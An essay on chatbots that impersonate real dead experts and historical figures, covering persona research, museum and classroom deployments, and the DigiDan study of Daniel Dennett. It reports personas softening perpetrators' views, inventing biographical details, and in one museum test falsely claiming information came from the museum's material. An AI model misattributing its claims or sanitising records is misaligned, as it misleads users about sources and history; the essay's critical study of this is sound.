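# Language models that speak as real dead experts: accuracy, consent and what users understand

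## How a language model comes to speak as a dead expert

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of books, articles and web pages, so the models can imitate people who appear in those collections. A user can ask a chatbot to answer as Sigmund Freud about a recurring dream, or as Charles Darwin about inheritance, and receive a fluent reply in the first person. Researchers call the assigned character a persona. Many personas are fictional characters or just job titles. A dead expert is different because the person held real opinions and earned a real reputation, and nobody can ask them about either.

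### ELIZA and the manner of a school

Programs imitated experts long before language models existed. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described an MIT program that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. It scanned each sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence against a template and put the pieces into a stock reply. It could turn any sentence of the form "I am" plus some words into "How long have you been" plus the same words, whatever they meant. ELIZA was a general conversation program. The therapist's style that made it famous came from a separate file of rules, the DOCTOR script, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, a website about the program's long-missing source code.

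That style came from the followers of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist whose non-directive therapy relies on open questions that build on what the client has just said. Weizenbaum chose it because it could conceal the program's lack of knowledge about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. Users could make the same assumption about the program, and Weizenbaum noted that they supplied the missing insight themselves. Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions* that the program was never meant as a therapy chatbot. In *Warning*, the psychiatrist Frances (2025) recounts that Weizenbaum was horrified when people gushed about its empathy.

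ELIZA imitated the style of Rogerian psychotherapy. It had no access to Carl Rogers's books and gave users no reason to think that he had a view of their troubles. A language model told to be Rogers has probably been trained on a good deal of text by and about him, and displaying his name suggests to users that the replies reflect what he would have said.

### Why a name is enough

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the result as a branching tree of possible continuations, with any one conversation following a single path. A model speaking as Freud may therefore give two different answers to the same question. The paper likens a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre because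 the model, unlike an actor in a scripted play, has not studied the part beforehand.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that a program cannot predict the next line of a Barack Obama speech well without some internal model of Obama. Training on human writing therefore produces rough models of many people, including their habits of argument and turns of phrase. When a prompt names Freud, words about childhood, wishes and resistance become more likely, and so does the prose style that accompanied them in the training text. Much smaller cues can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States had 38 states. Their explanation is that the old names counted as evidence of a nineteenth-century speaker.

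Commercial chatbots have a default character, the helpful assistant, which companies train them to play. In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the user is talking to this character in a machine-generated story. A user who asks for Darwin is asking the model to generate a different character, which can fade over a long conversation, an effect known as persona drift. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but it explains why a short instruction can change the model's behaviour so much.

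The quality of the result has depended heavily on the model. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it their dates, and asked it to continue them in the same style. A program they had trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples worked no better than showing it one. Newer models largely avoid this problem. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, report that when they ask GPT-6 for something from 1884, the answer usually reads as if written within four years of that date.

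Models still exaggerate period style. They fill dialogue with "thee" and "thou" where no novelist of the time would have used them, and they make women implausibly pious. On the *Chronologic* tasks where a model writes a passage for a given writer and period, the best score was 71.7, on a scale that puts genuine period answers at 90. *Chronologic* tests types of writer, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, rather than named individuals, so it bears only indirectly on Freud or Darwin. A model has more text to learn from when the person is famous, but that text also contains more clichés.

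### Prompt, archive and further training

Most imitations rely on a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation and the user usually does not see. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this the predominant approach, since it needs no extra training and draws on knowledge the model already has. That knowledge may include the expert's own books as well as textbook summaries, hostile reviews and misattributed sayings. The developer has no simple way to tell which of these shaped a given sentence.

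In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a language model can imitate a person when given only their name. They collected 23,536 interview transcripts of 1,000 public figures, had GPT-4.1 answer questions as some of those people, and compared its answers with what the same people had said in later interviews. Adding a Wikipedia profile to the name made almost no difference to how well the content matched, which suggests that the model could already draw on the person's biography when given only the name. Other language models, used as judges, rated the name-only answers as contradicting known facts about the person in 7 to 20 percent of cases, depending on how strict the judge was.

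Retrieval adds relevant passages from an archive to the model's prompt. To find them, software converts each stored passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. When Li and colleagues supplied the hundred most relevant earlier interview answers, the match in content improved under all three judges. A hundred answers picked at random helped less.

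Even when a model draws on a person's archive, its words may not be the person's own. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola (2025), in *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI*, built a Vincent van Gogh character from a 976-page biography and 863 letters to and from the painter. A language model acting as a screenwriter first turned these sources into 1,774 first-person "memories", more than half of them from the biography. A plain statement that Theo had urged his brother to moderate his pace became "My brother Theo pleads for slower strokes", a line Van Gogh never wrote. For each question, the system retrieves up to three memories for the model to work from.

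An automated check then found that the retrieved text supported 73 percent of the claims in GPT-4's answers when the system retrieved the rewritten memories, against 58 percent when it retrieved unaltered passages. About a quarter of the claims were still unsupported, and the check measured agreement with the rewritten memories, which is a weaker test than agreement with Van Gogh himself. Retrieval also leaves the model to fill in what is missing when even the closest passages are not very relevant. When asked about a date on which nothing much had happened, this system answered that it had no memory of it, though its developers tried only one such question.

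Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further, for example on one person's writings. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 638 essays by Lu Xun, the Chinese writer who died in 1936. They first trained it to predict the text of the essays, then trained it on several thousand exercises in answering questions as Lu Xun and rewriting neutral sentences in his style. It scored 0.94 on a measure of style match, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o, but the two models tied on the content of their answers to open questions. The tie is hard to interpret because GPT-4o had written the questions and reference answers from the essays, so the test partly measured agreement with GPT-4o's reading of Lu Xun.

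Li and colleagues compared the approaches on one small model, Qwen3-8B. They put the earlier interview answers into the prompt in date order, without searching for the most relevant ones.

| Measure | Name only | Name plus 100 earlier answers | Fine-tuned on the person's interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match in content (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Answers that contradict known facts | 14.7% | 13.8% | 16.6% |
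| Match in personality | 74.8% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 74.4% | 75.4% | 79.0% |

They conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what they know. The multiple-choice result doesn't fit that conclusion well, since the fine-tuned models picked the right fact more often but still made more errors when they spoke freely. The differences are also modest, and a larger model might retain more. Still, the *Chronologic* results show a similar pattern. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period prose raised its score for sounding like a human author of the time from 12 to 88 out of 100 but lowered its score on questions of knowledge and inference from 69 to 63.

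Fine-tuning also leaves the model's modern knowledge in place. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) describes Character-LLM, a system that trains a separate model for each historical figure on 1,000 to 2,000 written scenes. Its developers add what they call "protective experiences" to discourage anachronism. A more drastic remedy is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) discusses Talkie, which was trained on English text published before 1930. Training on old text limits a model to a period but doesn't make it speak as a particular person. In *Chronologic*, such a model composed period passages far less well than the leading commercial models.

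### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely an answer matches what the real person said, believed or would plausibly have said. Accuracy is whether the answer is true by present knowledge. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens give an example in which the two conflict. In the early twentieth century, reference works often explained beriberi as a fungal disease, but it is a nutritional deficiency. A faithful imitation of a physician from 1910 who held the common view would wrongly blame a fungus. It would be out of character if it correctly attributed the disease to poor nutrition and recommended a better diet.

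A history student wants to hear about the fungus and a patient wants to hear about the diet, so the developer has to decide which of them the persona is for. Otherwise the model may mix the two answers. In the same experiments, up to a fifth of some models' answers contained disclaimers that a certain fact was not yet known in 1914.

Accuracy is usually easier to check than fidelity to the person's views. Li and colleagues could test fidelity because their public figures had kept giving interviews, and they held back the most recent fifth to compare with the model's answers. A dead expert gives no new interviews, but a researcher can hold back some of the expert's letters and check whether the model reproduces the views in them. This tests only subjects that the expert wrote about. For questions that arose after the expert's death, there is nothing to compare the answers with, and specialists'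 opinions are an unreliable substitute. In a study by Underwood and colleagues, three specialists judged whether answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They agreed only moderately, and all three called the task difficult.

### What the answer might be

Suppose a Freud persona tells a user to distrust a sudden wish to change careers. The user could take the advice as a quotation from Freud, as an informed guess at his view, or as the model's own view written in his style.

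A sentence that a language model attributes to a dead expert deserves very little trust as a quotation unless the software shows the original passage beside it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophical paper on what language models inherit from human testimony, predicts that training preserves the general features of a practice better than exact wording or the identity of a source. So a model may reproduce the way psychoanalysts talk and still attach an invented sentence to one of them. Living people can have invented remarks attributed to them too. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns (2024) describes finding a remark about robots and emotion under his name on a clickbait website, which called him a professor at Cambridge. He teaches at Oxford and had no memory of speaking to the site. The paper assumes, for simplicity, that ChatGPT wrote the text.

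It is legitimate to make an informed guess about what an expert would have said. Biographers make such guesses and cite the letters and essays that support them, so readers can disagree. A persona usually answers in the first person without giving the supporting reasoning. The value of its answer depends on how much the expert wrote about the subject and whether anyone has tested the imitation on similar questions.

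When the expert wrote nothing relevant to a question, the model gives the kind of advice it would give anyway, in the expert's vocabulary. Advice given as Freud, for example, may be sensible, but Freud's reputation is no evidence that it is. A single reply can also mix his documented opinions with the model's additions without marking which is which.

These confusions misrepresent nobody when the character is fictional. Binns, who is alive, could say that the quotation was false and publish the correction. A dead expert cannot agree to the imitation, correct the record or answer for advice that turns out badly. Ordinary testimony comes from a speaker who takes responsibility for it, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that a language model's output has no such speaker. Putting a dead person's name on the output does not change this. Only the people who build, sell or use the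 persona can be responsible for the output, but it is not presented as their words.

Li and colleagues, whose models imitated public figures, withheld the list of names, the transcripts and the trained models because of the risk to those people. They write that the people represented gain nothing directly from such work and may be harmed by inaccurate simulations of themselves. They also say their method is not intended for any real-world deployment in which a model speaks as a represented person.

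## Historical figures in classrooms and museums

In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda, a 25-year-old software engineer at Amazon, released Historical Figures, an iPhone app that let people chat with personas of about 20,000 well-known people. The app ran on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and Apple's App Store listed it under education. Its personas included Jesus, Plato and Princess Diana, and users could unlock Adolf Hitler for 500 of the app's coins. NDTV (2023) reported that users were soon sending the app 4,000 to 5,000 questions every fifteen minutes.

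The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* quotes an app's persona of Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Nazi campaigns of genocide, as saying that "my actions went much further than I intended" and that he had come to regret the acts committed under his command. The app also generated the claim that Joseph Goebbels had tried to prevent violence against Jews, according to Makhortykh (2024) in *AI and the Holocaust*, a paper for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress.

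Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania with a master's degree in history, tested the app's Henry Ford persona. He expected it to give a stock answer about the assembly line and to fail on Ford's antisemitism. The persona told him that Ford's reputation rested on "a few isolated incidents". In The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*, Cooper also describes a reply in which Ford calls his anti-Jewish articles "wrong and offensive" and says he deeply regrets them. Cooper said it was as if all these ghosts had "hired the same PR consultants". The regret has some basis in the record, because the real Ford publicly apologized in 1927 while facing a libel suit. But his newspaper had published such articles for years, so they were not isolated incidents.

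### Why the perpetrators apologised

By 2023 OpenAI was using people's ratings of sample answers to train its models to follow instructions and avoid offensive text. A prompt that names Himmler makes the reply likely to mention his crimes, and the safety training makes it unlikely to defend them. A reply in which Himmler expresses regret for his crimes is consistent with both tendencies, and with the moral judgement in most of what people have written about him since.

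Chadda's own software had a similar effect. He said he discarded any reply he detected as racist, sexist or hateful, so users would rarely have seen an accurate portrayal of Himmler. When a Reddit user pointed out that GPT-3 flagged controversial content, he accepted that this was a limitation.

The tendency has persisted in models newer than GPT-3. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested such models on characters from four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and found that the less moral the character was, the worse the portrayal. The models had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced their scheming with crude aggression. The paper hypothesizes that safety training is the cause. Its characters were fictional, and making a villain crudely aggressive is a different failure from making one remorseful. Still, both results suggest that a model can have accurate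 information about what a person was like and be unable to speak like them.

Chadda defended the evasive answers as realistic, since a politician "is going to give a political answer". That is a fair point about Ford, who might well have talked about isolated incidents to a reporter, but it doesn't explain why some simulated figures expressed remorse that the real people never showed.

A persona has softened views when it expresses milder or more acceptable opinions than the person held. Futurism noted that the app's Andrew Jackson championed racial equality, although the real president owned almost a hundred slaves. Invented biography is a separate fault. When Cooper asked the Fred Trump persona about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy, it described the occasion in detail. A third fault is anachronism, as in PC Gamer's *Lee Harvey Oswald loves Morrowind*. Oswald died in 1963, and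 the video game came out in 2002. A persona that repeats an outdated belief the person really held commits none of these faults.

One of the app's warnings said that it "uses limited data to best guess" what a conversation might have looked like. Users who read this learn that some answers may be wrong but cannot tell which. In Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate*, the historian of technology Ekaterina Babintseva objects that the program hides its sources, whereas a historian's footnotes let readers see how an account was put together.

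### Anne Frank and the question of blame

Two years later the same evasiveness appeared in software built for schools. SchoolAI, a company in Utah, lets teachers set up chatbots for their classes and follow the conversations on a dashboard. Its own collection of historical figures included Martin Luther King Jr. and Anne Frank. In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried the Anne Frank persona and found that it avoided holding the Nazis responsible for her death. It suggested remembering the importance of learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame".

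Wilkins, in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, reports two objections from Schönemann. His first, that the persona "violates every premise of Holocaust-education", is about its answers. His second is that it is "a kind of grave-robbing", done for people's enjoyment with no regard for the real Anne Frank. Better answers would address only the first objection.

SchoolAI replied to the first one in *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025). Staff say they reviewed the system prompts and found nothing that would directly minimise the Holocaust, but the prompts did require the persona to keep its answers short, stay in character and stick to the lesson's theme. When asked "Who killed you?", the persona had said that it died of illness in a concentration camp and then changed the subject to a better future. SchoolAI added instructions to answer hard questions directly and to give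 historical context even when that means leaving the character. In the company's example of a corrected answer, the persona names Bergen-Belsen and describes the family's discovery and deportation. A bracketed note, outside the character, then states that the Nazi regime orchestrated the Holocaust.

This is a real improvement, and it works by breaking character. The parts that stay in character are still awkward. Frank's diary stops three days before her arrest in August 1944, so she left no account of the camp, and any first-person answer about her death is someone else's writing. The corrected persona also says that she believed in people's goodness "despite the tragedy", but the famous line behind this comes from the diary, which she wrote before she was arrested.

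SchoolAI also promised guidelines for figures connected with atrocities, content warnings, pointers to reliable sources and an advisory board that would discuss role-play first. It kept its historical personas. Teachers had told the company that students loved them and that the answers were "mostly accurate", though the teachers wanted more detail and direct citations.

The practice continued elsewhere despite the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots and AI Are Pushing the Boundaries Across US Classrooms* (2025) describes a teacher, Nate Fairchild, who customised a chatbot to pose as Elie Wiesel while his eighth-graders summarised a passage from *Night*, Wiesel's Holocaust memoir. He asked them, "Is that gonna get weird?" Students used to classroom chatbots did not object.

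Dimensions in Testimony, a USC Shoah Foundation project, uses an older method to let students question survivors. The survivors recorded answers to a large number of questions while they were alive, and software matches a student's question to the most suitable recording. Makhortykh explains that the program selects a reply rather than writing one. The match may be poor, but every word comes from the survivor. This method can't be used for Anne Frank because she died without recording any answers.

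### Sixty-four instructions for Hedy Lamarr

In the summer of 2024 a doctoral researcher with a background in German history museums used an ordinary language model to build a persona of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American film star who also co-invented a technique for radio communication. The researcher had found earlier personas generic and wanted to base this one on sources, including interviews, documentaries, patents and a ghostwritten autobiography that Lamarr disowned.

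The grounding consisted of 64 written instructions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They covered Lamarr's life, inventions and own remarks, and set limits on tone and subject. The system had no archive to search, so the model filled any gap from its general training. Visitors to an exhibition in Bergen, Norway, met the persona in a scene set in a Hollywood café in 1951, a few minutes before a press conference. The persona had to keep its replies short, avoid modern language and show no knowledge of later years.

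Visitors liked the Hedy Lamarr persona, especially those new to chatbots, but its maker thought the dialogue was hollow. Lamarr's parents had opposed her first marriage because the husband, an arms manufacturer, had connections to Mussolini and Hitler. One of the instructions was to mention this, but the persona spoke only of "a difficult marriage". Lamarr's parents were Jewish, but when a user asked about her heritage, the persona called it "one of culture and resilience". It also placed *Ecstasy*, the film that made her notorious, in the 1940s, although the instructions dated it to 1933. The maker banned words such as "delve" and "tapestry", but the model followed only some of the rules.

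In these cases the developer had put the correct date and the fascist connections in the prompt, and GPT-4o mini still produced something vaguer or wrong. A stronger model would probably follow the instructions more closely. But retrieval also works by adding text to the prompt, so the Lamarr project suggests that it may not reliably prevent such errors.

The Lamarr persona also surprised the researcher who made it with an answer that described simulating someone's voice without consent as a violation of personal rights. The researcher had not cloned Lamarr's voice, but had animated an image inspired by her and attributed invented words to her. The researcher has since proposed a program that would instead guide visitors through Lamarr's letters, patents and press clippings and include an explanation of its limits.

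### Two museums in Copenhagen

For a 2024 exhibition about overlooked women artists, the National Gallery of Denmark presented a persona of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen. Unlike Lamarr's maker, the gallery used retrieval to confine its persona to a curated set of source materials. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) reports that this left the persona with no answer to most of the questions visitors might ask. A Danish art critic complained of "polite and profoundly bland answers". The persona could not tell her what the sculptor loved or hated, or what she thought of her contemporaries. Few artists leave a written answer to everything a visitor might want to know, and the paper does not attribute the persona's gaps to poor engineering.

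*Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (Engstrøm and Løvlie, 2025) reports a small test of the trade-off at the Workers' Museum, also in Copenhagen. Visitors tended to walk past a group of mannequins representing striking nineteenth-century workers without stopping. The researchers, from the IT University of Copenhagen, used ChatGPT to give the mannequins something to say. The workers were invented, so there was no real person to misquote.

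All three personas received the museum's background material, but they had different instructions for questions it didn't cover. Lars had to say that he knew nothing about the matter and ask for another question. Jørgen had to steer the conversation back to a topic in the material. Erik had no instructions for such questions. Ten people, two of them from the museum's education staff, spoke to the mannequins while a researcher typed their questions into ChatGPT and played the answers aloud.

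Most people preferred Erik, the persona with no restrictions. Lars could not name his favourite food or say whether he had any pets, and his stock reply soon annoyed people. The museum staff had worried about misinformation beforehand, but they also much preferred Erik.

Across 108 questions, the researchers found no factual errors and ten departures from the instructions. In several sessions, a persona falsely claimed that information came from the museum's material. The absence of errors is encouraging, but it is partly due to the choice of character. Erik is fictional, so nothing he makes up about his childhood can be shown to be wrong, whereas a persona of Darwin that made up a childhood pet would be inventing facts about a real person.

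In a second round, three fourteen-year-old girls talked to two new workers. Mads answered from the story of a character in a historical novel, and Jens from factual articles about the period. The girls wanted personal stories but could not clearly tell how the two differed, apparently because Jens sometimes made up a family life that was not in the articles.

Engstrøm and Løvlie concluded that museums should choose kinds of conversation where factual reliability matters less. Their students had already made a fortune-telling Viking sorceress for the National Museum of Denmark, and few people would take a fortune as a statement of fact. At the Workers' Museum, a factory owner persona could defend the working conditions of the time, and visitors could argue back. Other personas could speak for rival factions in the labour movement.

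Treating the answers as fiction is sensible and honest for invented characters, provided visitors understand that this is what they are hearing. But a factory owner is useful only if he defends the indefensible with conviction, and *Too Good to be Bad* found that models are weak at playing such characters. The approach also works poorly for named experts. People consult Freud or Darwin to learn what that person thought, and a museum that tells them to treat the answers as fiction removes their reason for asking.

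### Ask Eddie

In May 2026 the Museum of Public Relations in New York launched Ask Eddie, a persona of Edward Bernays (1891–1995) that answers spoken or typed questions in a synthetic version of his voice. Bernays, a nephew of Freud, promoted cigarettes to women as "Torches of Freedom" and is widely known as the father of public relations. The public relations firm Edelman helped build the persona. According to the museum's press release, it is based entirely on Bernays's own writings, "more than one million words in all" (Museum of Public Relations, 2026).

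The *Ask Eddie* page on the Museum of Public Relations' website lists 35 titles, including the books *Propaganda* and *Crystallizing Public Opinion*, along with recordings made between 1986 and 1995. At least one title appears to be a newspaper profile of Bernays, so "entirely" may be a slight exaggeration. The list does not include his long 1965 memoir, *Biography of an Idea*, but the museum does not present the list as complete.

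A million words is also far too little text to teach a model to converse fluently. The system is almost certainly built on a general language model, so the archive can't be the source of everything in an answer.

Bernays's relatives gave permission. Shelley Spector, who heads the museum, said in the release that the project depended on "the agreement and support of the Bernays family", and PR Daily's *‘Ask Eddie’ LLM makes the father of PR’s wisdom available* also reports that it has their blessing. In BookMarketingBuzzBlog's *Museum of Public Relations Founder Shelley Spector Speaks Out* (2015), Spector recalls Bernays saying that he wanted a museum of this kind, and describes collecting books and photographs from his house soon after he died. He also sat for her recordings over several years. None of this means he agreed to a machine that gives new advice in his voice, and how far heirs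 can agree on a dead person's behalf is a question for law and ethics.

The Museum of Public Relations' terms of use describe the persona's replies as AI-generated interpretations that may contain errors and wording found in none of the sources. They forbid users to present the replies as real quotations and say that nobody should cite the persona as a primary source. Yet the museum's *Lesson Plans* advises teachers to frame it as "a primary source encounter". The same guide says that the persona offers no opinions beyond its source material, but then says that it can respond to hypothetical scenarios about current issues.

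The two assurances cannot both be true. When PR Daily asked how to handle a fast-paced news cycle, the Bernays persona advised against chasing every headline and recommended finding out what people were truly anxious about. The reporter called this "good, timeless advice", and it may be. Bernays may have written something similar about newspapers and radio, or the advice may be the general model's standard answer given in his voice. A practitioner cannot tell which from the reply, and neither the release nor the website reports any test of how often the answers match the archive.

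The museum plans to add more personas, including the journalist Walter Lippmann and the publicist Ivy Lee. It records users' conversations and may publish them without identifying details, possibly in a book with the working title *Asking Eddie*.

### What retrieval can repair

Retrieval is most useful for keeping a persona from inventing biographical details. If the archive contains the date of a film or the name of a patron, the model has a good chance of repeating it correctly, and the software can show the user the source. At the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library, the persona Talk to TR draws on a large collection of Roosevelt's own papers. *The Living Library* (2026) presents the ability to trace the persona's claims to real documents as its main advantage over personas built from a written profile. But software must first convert scans and handwriting into searchable text, and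 its errors carry over into what the persona retrieves.

If the archive doesn't cover a question, the developer has to choose whether the persona declines to answer or improvises. Declining keeps the persona accurate but makes it dull, as happened with Carl-Nielsen's, while improvising makes it more engaging but leads it to make things up. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola add that simple retrieval tends to give shallow, disconnected answers even when it finds something, so they rewrote Van Gogh's life as first-person memories. This moves some of the invention to an earlier stage, where a human editor could check it.

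Drawing on a historical figure's own documents only partly prevents anachronism. An archive that ends with the person's death doesn't mention video games, but the model's training data does, and users bring them up. Developers therefore need a separate rule about the persona's date and a check on its replies. *The Living Library* treats references to later events as a separate fault that having the right documents does not remove.

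Softened views are the hardest problem to fix by giving the model source documents. Suppose a developer gave a Ford persona every issue of his newspaper. A question about Jews would retrieve the relevant articles, but the model would still have to express their views as Ford. The Lamarr persona had the uncomfortable facts in its prompt and left them out. The developer could avoid this by showing the retrieved article in full, or by adding a note outside the character, as SchoolAI did. Either works because the persona no longer has to convey the unpleasant part.

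The choice of archive can also make a person seem more benign than they were. Ford's papers would include his apology, and a persona could quote it accurately while leaving a false impression of him. Bernays is a more delicate case because he spent his career presenting clients in a favourable light, and an archive of his own words contains his own version of the cigarette campaign and of his work for the United Fruit Company in Guatemala. The museum encourages students to challenge his persona on the ethics of such campaigns, but to do that well they would first need to read other people's accounts.

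### What pupils may gain

These faults have to be weighed against any benefit the personas have for learning. Hopes for that benefit are high, but there is little evidence of it. It is easy to believe that the personas appeal to people. Visitors in Copenhagen had ignored the mannequins, but test users asked them about their feelings and daily lives.

In *Conversations for Learning*, Shanghvi, Thakare and colleagues tested five personas with 52 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at an English-medium school in urban India. They used retrieval and a ChatGPT model to simulate Gandhi, Einstein, Benjamin Franklin, Leonardo da Vinci and Chanakya, the ancient Indian adviser on statecraft. The pupils received reading material a week in advance. Each pupil then questioned one persona per session over five sessions, with a teacher and a researcher in the room.

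The researchers report that pupils moved from factual questions to ethical and hypothetical ones. One pupil asked Gandhi why he had fought for freedom and what would have happened without his difficulties in Africa, asked Einstein whether relativity could be used for harm, and asked Franklin for his views on slavery. These are good questions, and few of them have answers that a pupil could quickly find in a textbook.

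However, they all came from one pupil. Shanghvi and colleagues collected logs from the whole group but analysed only that child's conversations, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The study had no comparison group and did not test what the pupils learned. The progression is doubtful, because the pupil was already asking Gandhi hypothetical questions on the first day and asked Chanakya "Why are you famous?" on the last. Any progress may also be partly due to the advance reading.

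The study also did not check the answers independently against the sources, and some of them seem sanitized. The Chanakya persona recommended openness as a way to reduce corruption and listed poor communication among a leader's weaknesses. The *Arthashastra*, the treatise that tradition attributes to him, discusses spies, poison and secret killings at length. A pupil who met only the persona would miss this and think of him mainly as an adviser on good management.

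A better use may be to have students examine the persona's answers. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes an assistant for exploring civil rights archives, predicts that history instructors will hand out the primary sources and have students judge the chatbot's answers against them. It says that historians would rightly reject a chatbot as the main interpreter of those sources, but that one could help students and the public find material in archives that are hard to search. Such a class could start by comparing the Chanakya persona's remarks on openness with the chapter on spies.

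## Can readers tell an imitation of Daniel Dennett from the man?

Readers can check a persona against its sources only if they know those sources. In 2022, researchers showed an imitation of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett to people who knew his work. Dennett, who had written about consciousness, free will and evolution for more than fifty years, was still alive and had agreed to the project. He answered the same questions as the model, so readers could compare its answers with his.

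*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports the results for DigiDan, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The researchers fine-tuned the model on most of Dennett's philosophical work, 15 books and 269 articles, according to Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025).

*How far can we get in creating a digital replica* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022), an earlier draft, describes the pilot versions. The team removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, because readers could tell that an answer came from a model if it reproduced them. They thought the better answers from a small pilot model were nearly as good as a first-year student's account of Dennett's views. The same model without fine-tuning did much worse.

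### Ten questions, five answers each

The researchers asked Dennett ten questions, including whether human beings have free will, whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain, and what he valued in the work of David Chalmers, another philosopher of mind. Dennett answered each in a short paragraph. The researchers then asked DigiDan the same questions and collected four answers to each. They applied mechanical checks, such as one on length, but did not pick out the best answers. This was important because the pilot models had produced both impressive and hopeless replies, so a hand-picked set would partly have tested the researchers' own judgement.

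Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick the human one. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* gives the average scores.

| Participants | Number of people | Questions answered | Average correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 5.1 | 2 |
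| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 10 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Ordinary online participants | 98 | 5 | 1.2 | 1 |

Dennett or Strasser had contacted the experts personally, and the researchers expected them to get at least 80 percent right. The blog readers did almost as well as the experts, perhaps because people who choose to take a quiz about Dennett on a philosophy blog tend to know his work. The ordinary participants, who only had to pick out the answer written by a human philosopher, did little better than chance.

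### What 51 percent means

The experts clearly did better than guessing, but an average of five out of ten can come about in different ways. An expert who recognised Dennett on four questions and guessed on the other six would get about five right. So would an expert who always ruled out three of the machine's answers and guessed between the remaining two. Ruling out bad answers probably contributed a lot to the score, because the machine's answers varied in quality. Dennett told Vice that most of them were "pretty good", but that a few were nonsense or plainly got his views wrong.

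The format also helped the machine. Each question included four answers from DigiDan, so one good answer could draw votes away from Dennett even if the other three were poor. Experts chose Dennett's answer 51 percent of the time and each machine answer about 12 percent of the time, on average. A person consulting a persona normally gets a single answer and cannot tell whether it is one of the good ones.

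No participant got all ten right. In *Farewell to a Beautiful Mind*, Boudry (2024) reports scoring nine. Boudry, a philosopher who had spent several months with Dennett at Tufts University commenting on a book chapter by chapter, still found the test "far from easy".

Readers could not reply to the model, which is one reason Eric Schwitzgebel insisted that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine. He suggested that a better Turing test would use a long discussion with someone who knew how chatbots work. DigiDan would probably have failed it. Strasser and colleagues found it fairly easy to expose their models by asking them about their own replies, and GPT-3 could handle only about 1,500 words at a time.

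### The robot with beliefs

On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of DigiDan's answers more often than Dennett's. One was whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose a DigiDan answer that said some robots already have beliefs and cited the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT. Only five chose Dennett's answer. He had written that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby".

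The experts had good reason for their choice. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was famous for arguing that a thing has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has beliefs and acts rationally. By that test, a chess computer has beliefs, because the practical way to predict its next move is to suppose that it believes its queen is under threat. Dennett was also fond of mentioning Brooks's robots. He became much more sceptical about artificial intelligence late in life, but those remarks make up a small part of his writing. DigiDan's answer gave the position Dennett had defended at length, and the experts recognised it.

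Eric Schwitzgebel says this answer was arguably truer to Dennett's body of work than Dennett's own answer. That is reasonable if fidelity means agreement with everything a person published, but wrong if it means agreement with what the person now thinks. People change their minds over a career, and a fine-tuned model produces something like an average of their views.

One reader of the blog post suggested giving recent writings more weight. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that a model may behave strangely if it relies too heavily on a small set of texts. Another suggestion was that Dennett had changed his view by thinking further, which DigiDan could not do.

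One paragraph that ends with a joke is weak evidence of what Dennett thought, and he might have reconciled the two positions if pressed. But the researchers discovered the conflict only because he was alive to answer. If he had died ten years earlier, the experts would have had good reason to accept DigiDan's answer as his.

### Indistinguishable is not the same as faithful

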